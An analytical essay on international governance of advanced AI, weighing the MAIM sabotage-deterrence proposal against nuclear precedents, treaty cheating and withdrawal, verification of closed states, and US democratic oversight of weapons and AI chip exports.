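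Hendrycks and Khoja therefore reject some of the objections in Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, which compares MAIM with MAD point by point. One objection is that victims may be unable to trace an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the risk of sabotage deters a developer whether or not it can identify the saboteur. The developer does suffer the losses either way, but a government that can't tell who attacked it may retaliate against the wrong country.

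The proposal also assumes that a state can tell how far its rival's AI project has progressed, recognise when to act, and disable the project without starting a war it would regret.

### Can a state see how close its rival is?

Spies and satellites can track a rival's chips and data centres much more easily than its ideas. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because better algorithms had made up for fewer chips. American officials might also mistake a harmless project for a race to superintelligence and attack, for example if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud-computing service.

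Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose that there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is close to superintelligence. Suppose also that intelligence agencies would recognise such a project 90 percent of the time, but would raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there was none. The probability that an alarm is correct is

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32.

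About two alarms in three would be false.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to help, because a state could use it to demand inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the institute that drafted the strict treaty described earlier, calls this circular, since a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It isn't entirely circular, because a government can already find very large data centres and could demand inspections at all of them without knowing what the chips are doing. But it would then be threatening many harmless sites, whose owners would have good reason to resist.

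### Where is the red line?

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation of AI without human researchers. They think this is the most plausible route to a sudden, decisive lead.

MIRI objects that this line comes very late and that a developer can approach it gradually. AI systems take over a little more of the research each year, and no single step looks like grounds for an attack. A model built to write ordinary software also gets better at AI research, whether or not its developer intended that, and can improve further after training. Some people expect a recursion to move too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months or years under most projections, and that governments could agree on earlier lines if it proved faster.

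They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on essential infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has shut down the American power grid. But an attacker knows when it is trying to black out a country, while a developer might sincerely believe that its research had not crossed the line.

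MIRI would draw the line earlier, at activities outsiders can monitor, such as making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. This would make violations easier to recognise but prevent the development of much useful AI. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also contributed to the Perry World House collection, would use threats of force only in extreme cases, to enforce safety and security standards that governments had already defined. A state would then know how to avoid attack, but defining the standards would require a kind of agreement that rivals have not reached.

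### Can sabotage stop a project?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are easy targets because the largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, laboratories have poor security, and a hostile power could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Damaging such a project is easier than stopping it. Developers save copies of a model during training, so after sabotage they can resume from an earlier copy. MIRI points out that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A developer could also spread training across many sites. Michael Mazarr of RAND writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

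Suppose an attack nevertheless destroyed nine-tenths of a country's computing power. If training became three times as efficient every year, as in the earlier estimate for chip controls, better algorithms alone would make up the loss in about two years. New chips would shorten the recovery, and the country would probably hide or protect the data centres it rebuilt.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also concludes that deterrence could slow AI but not stop it permanently. This objection is weaker than it seems, because Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to gain some years to set up a more reliable system with inspections. They add that a developer under threat would have to spend money on protection instead of research. But if developers protected their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, rivals could attack them only with missiles, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* warns would be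 dangerously unstable.

The attacker also risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide not to attack because they feared nuclear war more than a possible American superintelligence. If American leaders expected this, the threat of sabotage would not deter them.

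### Would a threatened state strike early?

Suppose that an attack would certainly stop a rival's project. It looks worthwhile when

p × D > C,

where p is the probability that the rival is about to succeed, D is the harm its success would do, and C is the expected cost of attacking. With the probability of 0.32 from the false-alarm example, D has to be about three times C. But if leaders believe that defeat would be a hundred times worse than the attack, a suspicion of just over 1 percent is enough. The people most convinced that superintelligence will decide everything therefore have the most reason to attack on poor evidence.

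AI Frontiers describes how two rival governments might decide to attack first because each expects the other to do so. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned in 2025 of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging the leaders or stealing their models. They argue that agreed steps and regular communication would slow such a crisis.

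Governments don't need a published theory to attack one another. But under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), they would prepare attacks and leave their own AI projects exposed, and both make a sudden attack easier. In a crisis, the agreed steps would restrain leaders only if they believed they had time to follow them.

A country that is behind in AI may also prefer its rival's project to survive. In the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller suggests that China might let American companies reach advanced AI first, copy their work and try to put it to better use. China would then want spies inside American laboratories and have little reason to bomb them.

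### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have carried out the kind of attack that MAIM proposes against countries trying to develop nuclear weapons or suspected of it. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq, which might have used the reactor to make plutonium, still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991.

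The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had no firm nuclear weapons programme before Israel attacked the Osirak reactor. She argues that the attack blocked one route to a bomb but made Iraq more determined to get one, and led Saddam Hussein to start a secret programme. IAEA inspectors kept checking Iraq's declared nuclear fuel but did not discover the secret programme until after the Gulf War.

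Israel's attack on Syria in September 2007 worked better. It destroyed a building in the eastern desert that American officials identified as a reactor built with North Korean help. Syria did not retaliate, perhaps partly because Israel refused to confirm the attack for more than ten years. There is no public evidence that Syria built another reactor. Syria cleared the site and put up a new building. IAEA inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium, but Syria then refused for years to let them return. The agency concluded in 2011 that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

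In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed nuclear scientists, and the United States joined the attack with its largest conventional bombs. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later said the delay was up to two years. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar. It also suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors left in early July. They later returned to some undamaged sites, but in May 2026 they still could not enter the bombed ones.

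The bombing destroyed centrifuges, but inspectors can no longer confirm where Iran's highly enriched uranium is, and that uranium needs little further enrichment for use in a bomb. An attack on data centres could similarly destroy the chips but leave a copy of the model's weights on a disk elsewhere, and the government attacked would have good reason to stop declaring its sites.

Syria's reactor was a single building that the country could not easily replace. The American and Chinese AI industries are much larger, and both countries make or design the equipment they need to rebuild. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme and asked whether Moscow would cooperate. They did not go ahead, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. These cases suggest that strong states mostly carry out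 preventive attacks on weaker ones, so they provide little support for a system in which two nuclear powers would threaten each other with such attacks.

### Would superintelligence cancel nuclear deterrence?

The essays in the Perry World House collection, which RAND published, differ on how closely an AI race resembles a nuclear one. They are mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people.

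Fearon doubts that AGI would let any country escape nuclear retaliation. To disarm a nuclear rival, a country would have to find submarines, mobile missiles and hidden bombers and destroy them almost at once, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse. The rival could build decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. North Korea is far weaker than the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. If Fearon is right, the leader in AI can't simply conquer other nuclear powers, and they have much less reason to attack its data centres.

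Mueller replies, in effect, that what leaders believe matters more than whether they are right. A government that wrongly expected a rival to neutralise its nuclear weapons might still attack. He therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI would do for its armed forces. That will be difficult in the United States, because companies raise money by making such claims.

Sarah Kreps and Brundage disagree about the speed of AI development. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when governments are guessing at each other's progress, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage thinks the pace itself is dangerous because companies and countries neglect safety to keep up. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but governments are unlikely to be open while they fear sabotage.

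### Protection or détente

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. MAD discouraged a first strike by making retaliation certain, whereas MAIM relies on the constant threat of a first strike. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each protect its own by dispersing data centres, defending them and keeping spare capacity. He also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so neither side would have one particular moment at which to strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise aims to discourage attacks by making the AI industry more resilient.

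Mazarr's advice to protect data centres conflicts with the recommendation by Hendrycks and colleagues to leave them exposed. Protection makes an attack less tempting, but it also removes a rival's means of stopping a project that really is dangerous. Mazarr's plan is safer if AI advances gradually. If one country could suddenly gain a decisive lead, its rivals would have only a promise to rely on.

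In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) calls for the superpowers to reduce their rivalry first, through a rapid move to détente (a deliberate easing of tension) based on AI arms control. He begins with Henry Kissinger's 1957 argument that a threat to start an all-out nuclear war was not credible because carrying it out would be catastrophic for everyone. The Cuban missile crisis showed how dangerous such threats were, and Washington later turned to arms control. Ferguson expects détente to ease the race between American AI companies too.

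The last steps of MAIM have the weakness that Kissinger described, since bombing data centres in China or the United States could start a nuclear war. But the Cold War doesn't show that détente can come first. Washington and Moscow signed their first treaty limiting missiles in 1972, ten years after the Cuban crisis. By then, each had forces that could survive an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja can cite this as evidence that rivals negotiate once each is vulnerable to the other. However, those negotiations were safer because neither side could destroy the other's weapons by striking first, while MAIM would leave both sides' AI projects open to such a strike.

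## What happens when governments break or leave agreements?

Détente would leave each superpower relying on the other's promises. But governments can cheat on an agreement in secret, withdraw with notice, refuse to join, or change course after an election. Governments have done all four with nuclear or biological weapons, and some of those governments were democracies.

### Cheating in secret: the Soviet Union

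The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids its members to develop, make or stockpile germ weapons. The Soviet Union joined at the start while secretly expanding its programme. Much of the work went on at Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly made drugs and vaccines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

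In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away the hospital records. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980 but could not disprove the story, which some respected American scientists found plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme when he defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

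The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there, and no government lodged a complaint against it. The United States and Britain pressed Mikhail Gorbachev privately, partly because they did not want to weaken him while he was ending the Cold War. Under a 1992 agreement, Russia, Britain and the United States were to visit each other's suspect sites. The agreement broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened its military biological laboratories.

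### Withdrawing with notice: North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 IAEA inspectors took samples that suggested it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed after American officials accused it in October 2002 of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, because it had only one day of its old notice left.

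The other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal was lawful. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, but China opposed pressure and the Council took no action. North Korea extracted plutonium from about 8,000 spent fuel rods that inspectors had been monitoring and tested a bomb on 9 October 2006. The Council voted unanimously for sanctions five days later, nearly four years after the withdrawal.

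### Never joining: India, Pakistan and Israel

India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the NPT, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. India revealed its ability to build them with a test in 1974. Pakistan left other countries unsure of its ability until May 1998, when it held its first tests about two weeks after India tested again.

Israel hid its nuclear weapons programme even from the United States, its closest friend. American spy planes photographed the reactor at Dimona in 1958. American experts visited the site in the 1960s, but by later accounts Israel had first bricked up the lifts to the underground plutonium plant. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician, gave photographs of the plant to *The Sunday Times*. Israeli agents kidnapped him in Rome, and an Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

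The Security Council condemned India's and Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests but imposed no sanctions. The United States imposed sanctions, as its law required, but soon began to ease them. It lifted most of the rest in September 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

### Reversing course after an election: the United States

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers that it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent for 15 years, keep only a small stock of it, and accept close inspection. In return, the six powers lifted many of their sanctions. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced on television that the United States was leaving the deal and would restore its sanctions.

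Trump's supporters could reasonably argue that leaving the Iran nuclear deal was democratic. Its main limits would have expired in time, it did not cover Iran's missiles, and Trump had campaigned against it and won. President Obama had never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, because he could not have got the necessary two-thirds majority, so Trump could leave without a vote in Congress.

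Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then exceeded them in stages, reaching 60 percent enrichment in April 2021. European governments wanted to save the deal but could not replace the trade Iran was losing, because their companies feared losing access to the American market. An Iranian envoy named the American exit and the later strikes on Iran as root causes of the present crisis, in a speech to the UN that the Iranian newspaper Kayhan printed in 2026. The speech leaves out Iran's choices, including its refusal to explain uranium that inspectors had found at undeclared sites.

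### Who enforces, and where the veto stops them

The IAEA can report violations but not punish them, and even its reports depend on politics. Its board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025. According to a statement to the board published by the UK government (2026), the agency's statute requires the board to report such findings to the UN Security Council. The board delayed doing so twice, at first to give Iran time to choose a different path. It reported Iran on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with China, Russia and Niger against, according to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA reports Iran nuclear program to UN Security Council*.

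Russia and China have not always used their vetoes to protect Iran. After the board's previous report, in February 2006, they voted for several rounds of sanctions. The negotiators of the 2015 deal tried to ensure that no veto could stop those sanctions from returning. Under a clause known as snapback, if a party to the deal complained that Iran was in serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Vetoing that resolution would let the sanctions return.

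France, Germany and Britain used the clause, and the sanctions returned on 28 September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025). Russia and China replied that the three had no right to use it, and that the underlying resolution expired that October. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions, although 11 members voted for it, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The Council met on 27 October to discuss the IAEA's report, but only because members cannot veto a decision to hold a meeting, according to Kayhan.

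Snapback could formally restore the sanctions on Iran, but it could not make Russia and China apply them. The United States now plans a monitoring panel outside the UN, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Eleven countries set up a similar team for North Korea after Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel in March 2024. In both cases the experts might have investigated Russia, which has bought North Korean shells and which the United States accuses of sending fighter aircraft to Iran.

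Enforcement therefore falls to states that can restrict trade, withdraw aid or launch air strikes. The *Foreign Affairs* article, in Minval's translation, concludes that the nuclear order has always depended on the nuclear powers' willingness to use force if necessary. Powerful states enforce the rules selectively, as Pakistan's experience shows. Iran's envoy complained that Iran faces pressure while Israel, which has nuclear weapons and stays outside the NPT, enjoys support. Israel is not in breach of the treaty because it never signed it, but a government deciding whether to join could draw the same conclusion as Iran.

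Iran may follow North Korea out of the NPT. *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026) reports that on 1 November 2026 Iran's foreign minister said the country remained a member and kept its commitments. Later that month Kommersant reported that bills to withdraw were already before parliament. The chairman of parliament's security committee promised to pass them quickly once the country's leadership decided, which would give the decision what he called legal cover.

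### Are dictators more likely to seek the bomb?

Most studies that compare democracies with all other governments find little difference in how often they seek nuclear weapons. In *Making It Personal*, Way and Weeks (2014) argue that this comparison hides a large difference among dictatorships. In a personalist dictatorship, one leader controls the army, the party and the main appointments. He has a strong motive to seek the bomb, because it protects him from invasion without strengthening generals who might overthrow him. He also has fewer colleagues who can object to the cost.

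The evidence in Way and Weeks's 2012 draft covers most of the world's countries from 1946 to 2009. To help classify regimes, they used eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces. They used two independent lists of nuclear programmes and dropped each country from the data once it had the bomb. On one list, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4 percent of their years, compared with 2.7 percent for other governments. On the other list, the figures were 7 and 2.1 percent.

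Way and Weeks then adjusted for each country's number of land borders (a rough measure of how exposed it is), its material power and its wealth. They left alliances and past conflicts out of the main models because a dictator's own behaviour partly causes them. After the adjustment, a personalist regime had about five or six times the odds of pursuing the bomb in a given year. If another government had a 2 percent chance, fivefold odds would give a personalist dictator a chance of only about 9 percent.

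Counting years gives a lot of weight to long, failed programmes, such as Libya's from 1970 to 2003. Way and Weeks therefore also tested which regimes started programmes. In the simplest version of the test, personalist regimes were about 2.5 times as likely as other regimes to start one in a given year. This figure better reflects a regime's intentions, but it is less certain because the two lists contain only 17 and 15 starts, and some versions of the test fall short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

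The leader's past may explain part of the effect. According to a 2015 Arms Control Wonk post summarizing a separate study, former rebels were five times as likely to pursue nuclear weapons as similar leaders who had never rebelled. Many personalist dictators came to power by force, so the two studies may partly measure the same thing.

Seeking the bomb is also different from getting it. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, draws on the failures of Iraq and Libya, where leaders dominated decisions at the expense of the state's formal institutions. Five of today's nine nuclear powers (the United States, Britain, France, India and Israel) were democracies when they first tested or built a bomb. The evidence gives reason to worry about rulers whom nobody can restrain, but it does not show that elections keep a country from wanting the bomb.

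The motive that Way and Weeks describe could also apply to AI, since surveillance software and autonomous weapons might let a ruler depend less on soldiers who could turn against him. But the statistics don't carry over to AI, because it is useful to every kind of government.

### Are democracies' promises more credible?

In a democracy, more people can obstruct a leader who wants to break an agreement. If the legislature ratified the agreement, members who voted for it may oppose leaving. If the agreement is part of domestic law, a court can order the government to comply. Officials who object can talk to reporters, and a new government can open its predecessor's files. One study that Way and Weeks review found that democracies keep their NPT commitments more reliably than other members.

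Known violations fit this argument. Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria were all dictatorships when they broke their safeguards obligations. In the United States, by contrast, *The New York Times* revealed in September 2001 that the CIA had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials said the work was defensive and therefore legal, but outsiders could at least debate it, which nobody in Sverdlovsk had been free to do in 1979.

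But intelligence agencies look hardest at hostile states, so friendly violators may be missing from the list. South Korea was a democracy in 2000, when its scientists secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers. It disclosed the work in 2004 because it had accepted the Additional Protocol, which required it to declare such research. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not report South Korea to the Security Council. Democracies can also keep very large secrets in wartime. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and most of the members of Congress who voted to fund it did not know what it was.

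Elections create a different problem, because a new government can openly abandon a promise that would be hard to break in secret. Rules that make a treaty hard to leave also make it hard to ratify, so presidents often choose agreements that they can make, and their successors can drop, without anyone else's approval. A dictator may be able to promise more continuity, as long as he stays in power and doesn't change his mind.

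### Do governments sign only what they meant to do anyway?

Most governments keep most of their treaties, even when nobody threatens to punish them. Some scholars infer that enforcement matters little, and that clearer rules, technical help and openness are enough. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply that governments may comply because their treaties require little of them. They compare this to a school orchestra that has cut its rehearsals by three-quarters and still makes no more mistakes than another school's, possibly because it has switched to easier music.

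Governments likewise choose their treaties. Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent, and each gains by cheating while the other keeps its tariffs low. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5 percent holds if each side answers cheating with two rounds of punishment. With permanent punishment, the deepest cut that can hold is about 37 percent. The temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so deeper agreements need stronger enforcement.

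The early missile agreements support the theory of Downs and colleagues. The 1972 Interim Agreement froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at the number each side already had or was building. Later treaties made real cuts with little provision for punishment, which is evidence against the theory. Downs and colleagues answer that Soviet politics had changed so much by then that those treaties may have required less than they seem to.

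The Biological Weapons Convention suits their argument better than any of these treaties. President Nixon had ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969, so the convention required little of the United States beyond what it had already done. It required a large change from the Soviet Union, and it had no enforcement. If democracies do comply more often, this may be partly because they more often sign treaties that match their existing plans.

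The Shenzhen understanding that humans should take part in military decisions is shallow as long as both armies want that anyway. If the United States and China keep to it, that will be very little evidence of whether either would keep to a limit on training its best models.

### The same ways out of an AI agreement

A government that wanted to secretly break a limit on AI training could do the work inside an ordinary technology company, much as the Soviet Union hid biological weapons work inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk left victims, and two local pathologists hid tissue samples from the KGB. An illegal training run would leave mainly computer records, which its operator could delete.

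Withdrawal from an AI agreement would be more dangerous than it was for nuclear weapons, because a government can prepare legally and then move quickly. North Korea tested a bomb three years and nine months after leaving the NPT. By the earlier estimate, a government with 40,000 advanced chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about ten weeks. If it had bought the chips while complying with the agreement, other countries would have the notice period plus those ten weeks to respond.

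A treaty could penalise countries for leaving. Many American nuclear cooperation agreements let the United States demand its equipment and material back if the other country tests a bomb. Engineers have proposed chips that stop working unless the supplier regularly renews a digital licence. A buyer would have to trust a foreign supplier with the power to switch off its data centres, and China's suspicions about Nvidia's chips suggest that it would refuse. Neither measure would recover a model that the country had already trained.

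The NPT survived without India, Pakistan and Israel, but an AI agreement could hardly work without the United States or China, which have most of the world's computing power. Smaller countries outside the agreement would also matter if companies from member countries could train models in data centres there. A rule that applied to companies wherever they rented chips would prevent them from avoiding the agreement this way, as the American rule of November 2026 is meant to do for Chinese companies.

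After an election, a new government could abandon an agreement openly and perhaps without notice. President Trump's administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule four months after President Biden's administration issued it. Chinese negotiators would have to consider whether an American limit on training would outlast the president who signed it, particularly if it rested on his authority alone. They might accept small steps that both sides took at the same time, since neither would lose much if the other left. But such steps would be shallow in the sense Downs and colleagues use, and would restrain AI very little at first.

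### What outsiders can learn about a closed country

Foreigners can learn a lot about an American AI company without spying on it. They can read its building permits, its suppliers' accounts and its executives' testimony to Congress. Lawsuits also reveal internal documents, such as the emails that became public when Elon Musk sued OpenAI. Former employees give interviews, and courts usually protect reporters' right to publish leaks.

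An outsider studying a country without a free press or independent courts would still have satellite images, foreign records of chip sales, and whatever its companies chose to publish. Outsiders can learn a good deal about China from such sources. DeepSeek has described its methods and how many chips it used for V3, and anyone can test the models that Chinese developers release. But outsiders would struggle to learn about an unreleased model, an unreported accident, or an official order to train a model in secret. Ordinary business records have also become harder to get. In 2023 Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies, and Chinese data services restricted foreigners' access to corporate records.

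China might learn of American cheating from a newspaper, while the United States would have to rely on spies or inspectors in China. An equal number of inspections would therefore reveal more to the United States than to China. China's leaders may consider that unfair, but they would need to accept more inspection than an open society does for their promises to be equally believable. Secret American military projects would also need inspection, since the press may take years to find them.

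### AI as an aid to hiding and to finding

AI could also change how easily governments hide nuclear programmes. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes a race between tools for concealment and tools for detection. A language model might replace some of the experienced engineers a bomb programme needs, or help arrange centrifuges. A country might 3D-print parts that it would otherwise have to buy abroad, where export officials could notice. But analysts can use AI to search satellite images and spot suspicious purchases in trade records, and the organisation that monitors nuclear tests already uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes.

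Allison and Herzog expect concealment to improve steadily because companies develop general-purpose AI for profit. Detection has tended to improve in jumps after a failure, as when the discoveries in Iraq led to the Additional Protocol. They represent each side's ability by an index and use the gap between the two to estimate R, the number of secret weapons programmes that would escape detection over ten years. The chance of at least one is then

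1 − e⁻ᴿ.

The chances in the table are based on the assumption that governments start secret programmes at a rate of one every 20 years, or up to four times that rate if concealment gains a clear advantage. The table covers two cases, one in which detection improves at its usual pace and one in which governments pay for three large upgrades within six years.

| Scenario | Concealment tools double in power every | Usual improvements in detection | Three large upgrades |
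|---|---|---|---|
| AI levels off | 36 months | 16% | Under 1% |
| AI improves steadily | 25 months | 30% | 12% |
| AI improves very fast | 7 months | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog stress that these are not predictions. The highest figure depends heavily on the political assumption that attempts will rise, and without it the figure falls from 76 to 33 percent. They support the basic rate of attempts partly by counting the four clear secret programmes that other countries have uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. This count leaves out any programme that nobody found. AI can't supply fissile material, so a secret programme would still need a plant to make it. The comparison between the columns is more useful than the individual figures, and it suggests that better detection helps a great deal if AI improves slowly but much less if it improves fast.

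Secret AI projects would have similar tools and fewer physical constraints. A government could use AI to forge the records of a training run or to split the run among many sites. Inspectors could use AI to search those records for inconsistencies and to compare them with the sites' electricity use. The government would have an advantage if its best model was better than the inspectors', which would be most likely if it had already broken the agreement.

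## What happens when a democratic government bypasses its own procedures?

A government can keep every treaty it has signed and still bypass its own legislature or courts. Foreign inspectors can do nothing about that, so the remedy has to come from inside the country. The United States first faced this problem with nuclear weapons, and since 2025 it has had several similar disputes over AI.

### A secret kept from Congress

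The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and Congress never debated what the money was for. In 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson told a few leaders of the House and Senate about the bomb, and they agreed to hide the cost in the army's budget and discourage questions. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating wartime waste, had sent people to look into the project's plants but called them off at Stimson's request. He got a full briefing only on 25 April 1945, nearly two weeks after becoming president.

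Hiding the Manhattan Project's purpose from most of Congress was probably legal, since Congress did vote for the money. But members who did not know what the money was for could not judge whether to spend it. Secrecy had an obvious justification while Germany might have been building a bomb too, but it failed to keep out Soviet spies, who knew far more about the project than almost anyone in Congress.

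After the war Congress debated atomic energy in public. It rejected a bill that would have given military officers a large role, and passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act put five civilian commissioners, subject to Senate confirmation, in charge of the bombs and the plants that made them, and created a joint committee of Congress to oversee them. The armed forces could have a weapon only if the president directed it. In 1948 they asked for custody of the bombs, and Truman refused.

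Civilian control of US nuclear weapons gradually came to mean that the president alone could order a strike, although no statute establishes this rule. The practice began on 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when Truman ordered that nobody drop another bomb without his approval. Later presidents turned it into a formal system.

### One person's order

To order a strike, the president talks to advisers if there is time, reads out a code to prove their identity, and chooses a plan. The military then sends a coded order to the crews, who can launch land-based missiles within minutes. The president does not need approval from Congress or the defense secretary. Two officers must act together to launch a missile, which guards against a rogue officer but does not restrain the president.

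Nobody knows how well the officers' duty to refuse an illegal order would work. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the nuclear forces, told a Senate hearing in 2017 that he would not have carried out an order he thought illegal, but he could not say what would have happened next. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could be sure that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

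Defense Secretary James Schlesinger later said that in the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency, he told commanders to consult him before carrying out any unusual order. He had no legal power to overrule the president, though many people find his instruction reassuring. He was prepared to bypass the procedure because it included no check on the president's orders.

### Democracy or guardianship

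In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl asked whether a democracy should leave decisions about nuclear weapons to a few qualified people. He called this idea guardianship and traced it to Plato, who thought most people lack the knowledge to govern. There is a good case for guardianship in nuclear strategy, because the subject is technical, much of it is secret, and a mistake could be irreversible.

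Dahl replied that guardians would need moral judgment as well as technical knowledge, and that strategists have no special training in moral judgment. Technical knowledge doesn't settle how many foreign civilians a country may threaten to kill to deter an attack. Experts often have to guess even about the facts, since nobody has seen how leaders behave in a nuclear war. Dahl accepted that voters have to delegate many decisions, but he worried that Americans had delegated this one without any practical way to take it back. He didn't claim that the public was ready to decide, but suggested that citizens chosen by lot could study such questions at length with help from experts.

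Elaine Scarry, who teaches literature at Harvard, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that the US Constitution requires the people to consent to a war twice, once when Congress declares it and again when enough of them agree to fight. A conventional war needs hundreds of thousands of soldiers, who can refuse, desert or mutiny, while a nuclear war needs only a handful of people. Scarry concludes that no reform of launch procedures would be enough and that the weapons must be eliminated. She bases part of her argument on reading the Second Amendment, on the right to bear arms, as a way of spreading military power across the population. Courts have not adopted that reading, but her point about how few people a nuclear war needs doesn't depend on it.

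Defenders of sole authority reply that a missile from Russia would arrive in about half an hour, and one from a nearby submarine much sooner, so Congress could not vote in time. They add that the president has intelligence the public can't see, and that an enemy who expected a long debate might doubt that the United States would retaliate at all. They also argue that voters give a form of consent by choosing the president, as Congress does by paying for the weapons every year.

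Speed is a good reason to let one person order retaliation, although American submarines would survive an attack and the president could wait. A president who strikes first chooses the time, so speed is a poor reason to let one person start a nuclear war. Deterrence is a stronger reason. NATO has long relied on an American threat to use nuclear weapons first if NATO were losing a conventional war, and Russia might not believe that threat if Congress had to approve the strike. Weighing that benefit against the risk of a reckless president is the kind of judgment Dahl thought experts could not make for everyone else.

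Nobody had to take any of the following decisions about AI in half an hour.

### Chip licences for a share of the revenue

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for export licence applications (Tom's Hardware, *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*). Nevertheless, in August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from AI chips sold to China. In December, President Trump raised the share to 25 percent for the H200. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers a year later that Trump had first asked for 50 percent and that he himself had offered 15 (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

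In January 2026 the administration turned the payment into a tariff. Chips meant for China must now travel from Taiwan through the United States for the laboratory tests described earlier, and the government collects a 25 percent import duty when they enter. Chips that stay in American data centres are exempt. HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* points out that the import tariff is effectively a levy on exports.

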